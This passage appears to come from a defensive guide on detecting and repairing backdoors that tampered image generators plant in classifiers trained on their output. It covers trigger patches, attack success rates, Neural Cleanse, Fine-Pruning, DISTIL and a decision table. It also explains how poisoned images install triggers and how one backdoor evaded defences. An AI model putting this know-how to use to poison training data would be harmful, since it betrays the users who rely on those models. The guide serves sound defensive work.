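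Using the suspect generator as the purifier would be especially risky, because a generator that has learned to draw stripes on airplanes might restore the stripes on a test image instead of removing them.

### Why repair is harder with few photographs

The user needs trusted photographs to reconstruct triggers with Neural Cleanse, rank neurons for Fine-Pruning, and recover any accuracy lost in the repair. Holding photographs back for testing leaves fewer for training.

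Small test sets make the results hard to interpret. If a classifier is right about 80% of the time and the user tests it on 500 photographs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the three-point gain from the generated images. The user can get a better estimate by dividing the 4,000 photographs into five parts, training five times with a different part held back for testing each time, and combining the results. This reduces the margin to about 1.2 points.

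Further training of the infected classifier on clean photographs may not help much either. None of them shows the patch, so the training doesn't directly correct the classifier's response to it. The training might still remove the backdoor, but the user couldn't confirm this without the patch.

Repair is more promising if the user can recover the patch. They can paste it onto photographs of every class, keep the correct labels, and train the classifier on those photographs, which contradict what it learned from the poisoned images. A few hundred patched images were enough to install the backdoor, so a few thousand correctly labeled ones may be enough to remove it, though this is a prediction based on how the backdoor works.

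A repair is worthwhile only if it leaves the classifier more accurate than retraining on photographs alone would. For the WideResNet above, the drop in accuracy from the repair must be less than 2.69 points. The limit is higher for classifiers that gained more accuracy from the generated images.

### Newer defences

The three defences that the two groups report testing date from 2018 to 2023. In their paper on TEMPO-Diffusion, Aiken and colleagues identify three approaches to defence, but all of them apply to the generator: screening its starting noise, reconstructing its trigger and examining its output.

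*DISTIL* (2025), a newer method, may suit users with few labels because it needs no training data. It uses the suspect classifier's responses to guide a diffusion model towards patterns that resemble the classifier's trigger. The user can then scan the classifier, identify the target class and try to repair the classifier. The method relies on the tendency of backdoored classifiers to favour shortcut patterns that transfer between models. Eidolon's patch transfers to some extent, since the attacker computes it against CLIP and it also fools BLIP. It is still unknown whether *DISTIL* works on classifiers infected through generated images. Its diffusion model should not come from the suspected publisher.

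The published attack results may therefore overstate the danger to a user who tests the classifier. According to the Paper Notes summary, one limitation of Eidolon is that it assumes users apply no backdoor defence during training. The summary adds that users often skip such defences because they trust models they trained themselves.

### Comparing classifiers trained on different images

The user can also train a second classifier without the suspect images and compare it with the first. The second classifier could learn from the photographs alone, or from the photographs and another generator's images. Adding the other generator's images keeps more of the accuracy, but two generators adapted from the same tampered model may share a backdoor.

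Comparing the two classifiers on ordinary photographs would reveal little, because both can behave normally when the trigger pattern is absent. They will also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If one is right 80.01% of the time and the other 83.03%, as in the CIFAR-10 task, they could disagree on about 3% to 37% of the photographs.

The comparison becomes useful when the images carry the trigger pattern. An infected classifier should label an image of a dog with the trigger as a cat, while the other should usually still label it as a dog. Disagreement would be most suspicious if the infected classifier gave many different objects the same label and those images shared a visible pattern.

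Agreement between the two classifiers is weaker evidence, because the images may not contain the pattern, both classifiers may have learned the same backdoor, or the patch may fool even a clean classifier. Disagreement doesn't prove tampering either, since a generator can draw one class badly.

Once the classifier is in use, the user could run both classifiers on every incoming image and have a person look at the ones where they disagree. With small classifiers like these, that person might have to check a large share of ordinary images. This review makes more sense when both classifiers are accurate or when a mistake would be very serious.

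Lu and colleagues trained all the classifiers needed for such a test, using photographs alone, images from an untampered generator, or images from tampered ones. They compared the classifiers' accuracy but not their individual predictions. Aiken and colleagues came closer by measuring the attack success rate of classifiers trained on clean data as well as those trained on infected data. The large gap they found suggests that comparing classifiers could work when the trigger pattern is present, but they didn't test this as a defence.

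### A worked decision for 4,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images

The user in the earlier example, who has 400 photographs for each of ten classes and has generated 10,000 more images, should first measure how much the generated images help. Using the five-part method, they train one ResNet-20 on the photographs alone and another on both sets. If adding the generated images brings no clear gain, they should keep the classifier trained on photographs and stop there.

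If there is a gain, the user checks the generated images class by class, as described in the previous section. Suppose the "cat" folder contains many dogs and trucks. If these misplaced images have no visible feature in common, the generator may be unreliable, and the user can remove them and retrain. If the same patch appears on them, the user should discard the generator and all its images. Deleting only the patched images the user notices is risky, because even a few dozen left behind may install the backdoor.

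A user who has found a patch can test for the backdoor directly by pasting the patch onto 450 held-back photographs, 50 from each class other than "cat", and counting how many each classifier labels as cats. An infected classifier would label about 448 as cats at Eidolon's ASR of 99.66%, and about 226 at the lowest dose tested, which gave an ASR of about 50%. The nearly clean classifiers in Al Nahian and colleagues' filtering test had ASRs of about 3.5%, which corresponds to 16 photographs. These differences are large enough to see even with few photographs. If the classifier trained on photographs alone also labels hundreds of the patched photographs as cats, the patch works without a backdoor and retraining won't solve the problem.

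If the user finds no pattern, they can run Neural Cleanse on both classifiers. If only the classifier trained on generated images shows an unusually small trigger, that would be a reason to retrain it without those images. If both show one, the cause is more likely to be the photographs or a natural weakness of the class.

| What the user finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The generated images add no clear accuracy | Keep the classifier trained on photographs |
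| One class contains bad images with no shared pattern | Remove them, retrain and repeat the checks |
| One class contains a repeated pattern that the photographs lack | Discard the generator and its images, then retrain |
| The pattern changes the answers of only the classifier trained on generated images | Discard that classifier and the generator, then retrain |
| The pattern changes the answers of both classifiers | Discard the generator, and also screen incoming images for the pattern |
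| Neural Cleanse flags only the classifier trained on generated images | Retrain without those images |
| No warning signs, and the generator matches a trusted publisher's original | Accept the classifier for ordinary uses |
| No warning signs, but the generator comes from an unknown publisher | Accept only if a deliberate misclassification would do little harm |

In the last case, the user still can't rule out a faint pattern on correctly labelled images, since the Data-Chain Backdoor got past both Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. If the classifier sorts holiday pictures, three extra points of accuracy may be worth that risk. If it controls entry to a building, an attacker has a reason to show it the trigger pattern, so the user should retrain on photographs alone or use a generator from a source they trust.
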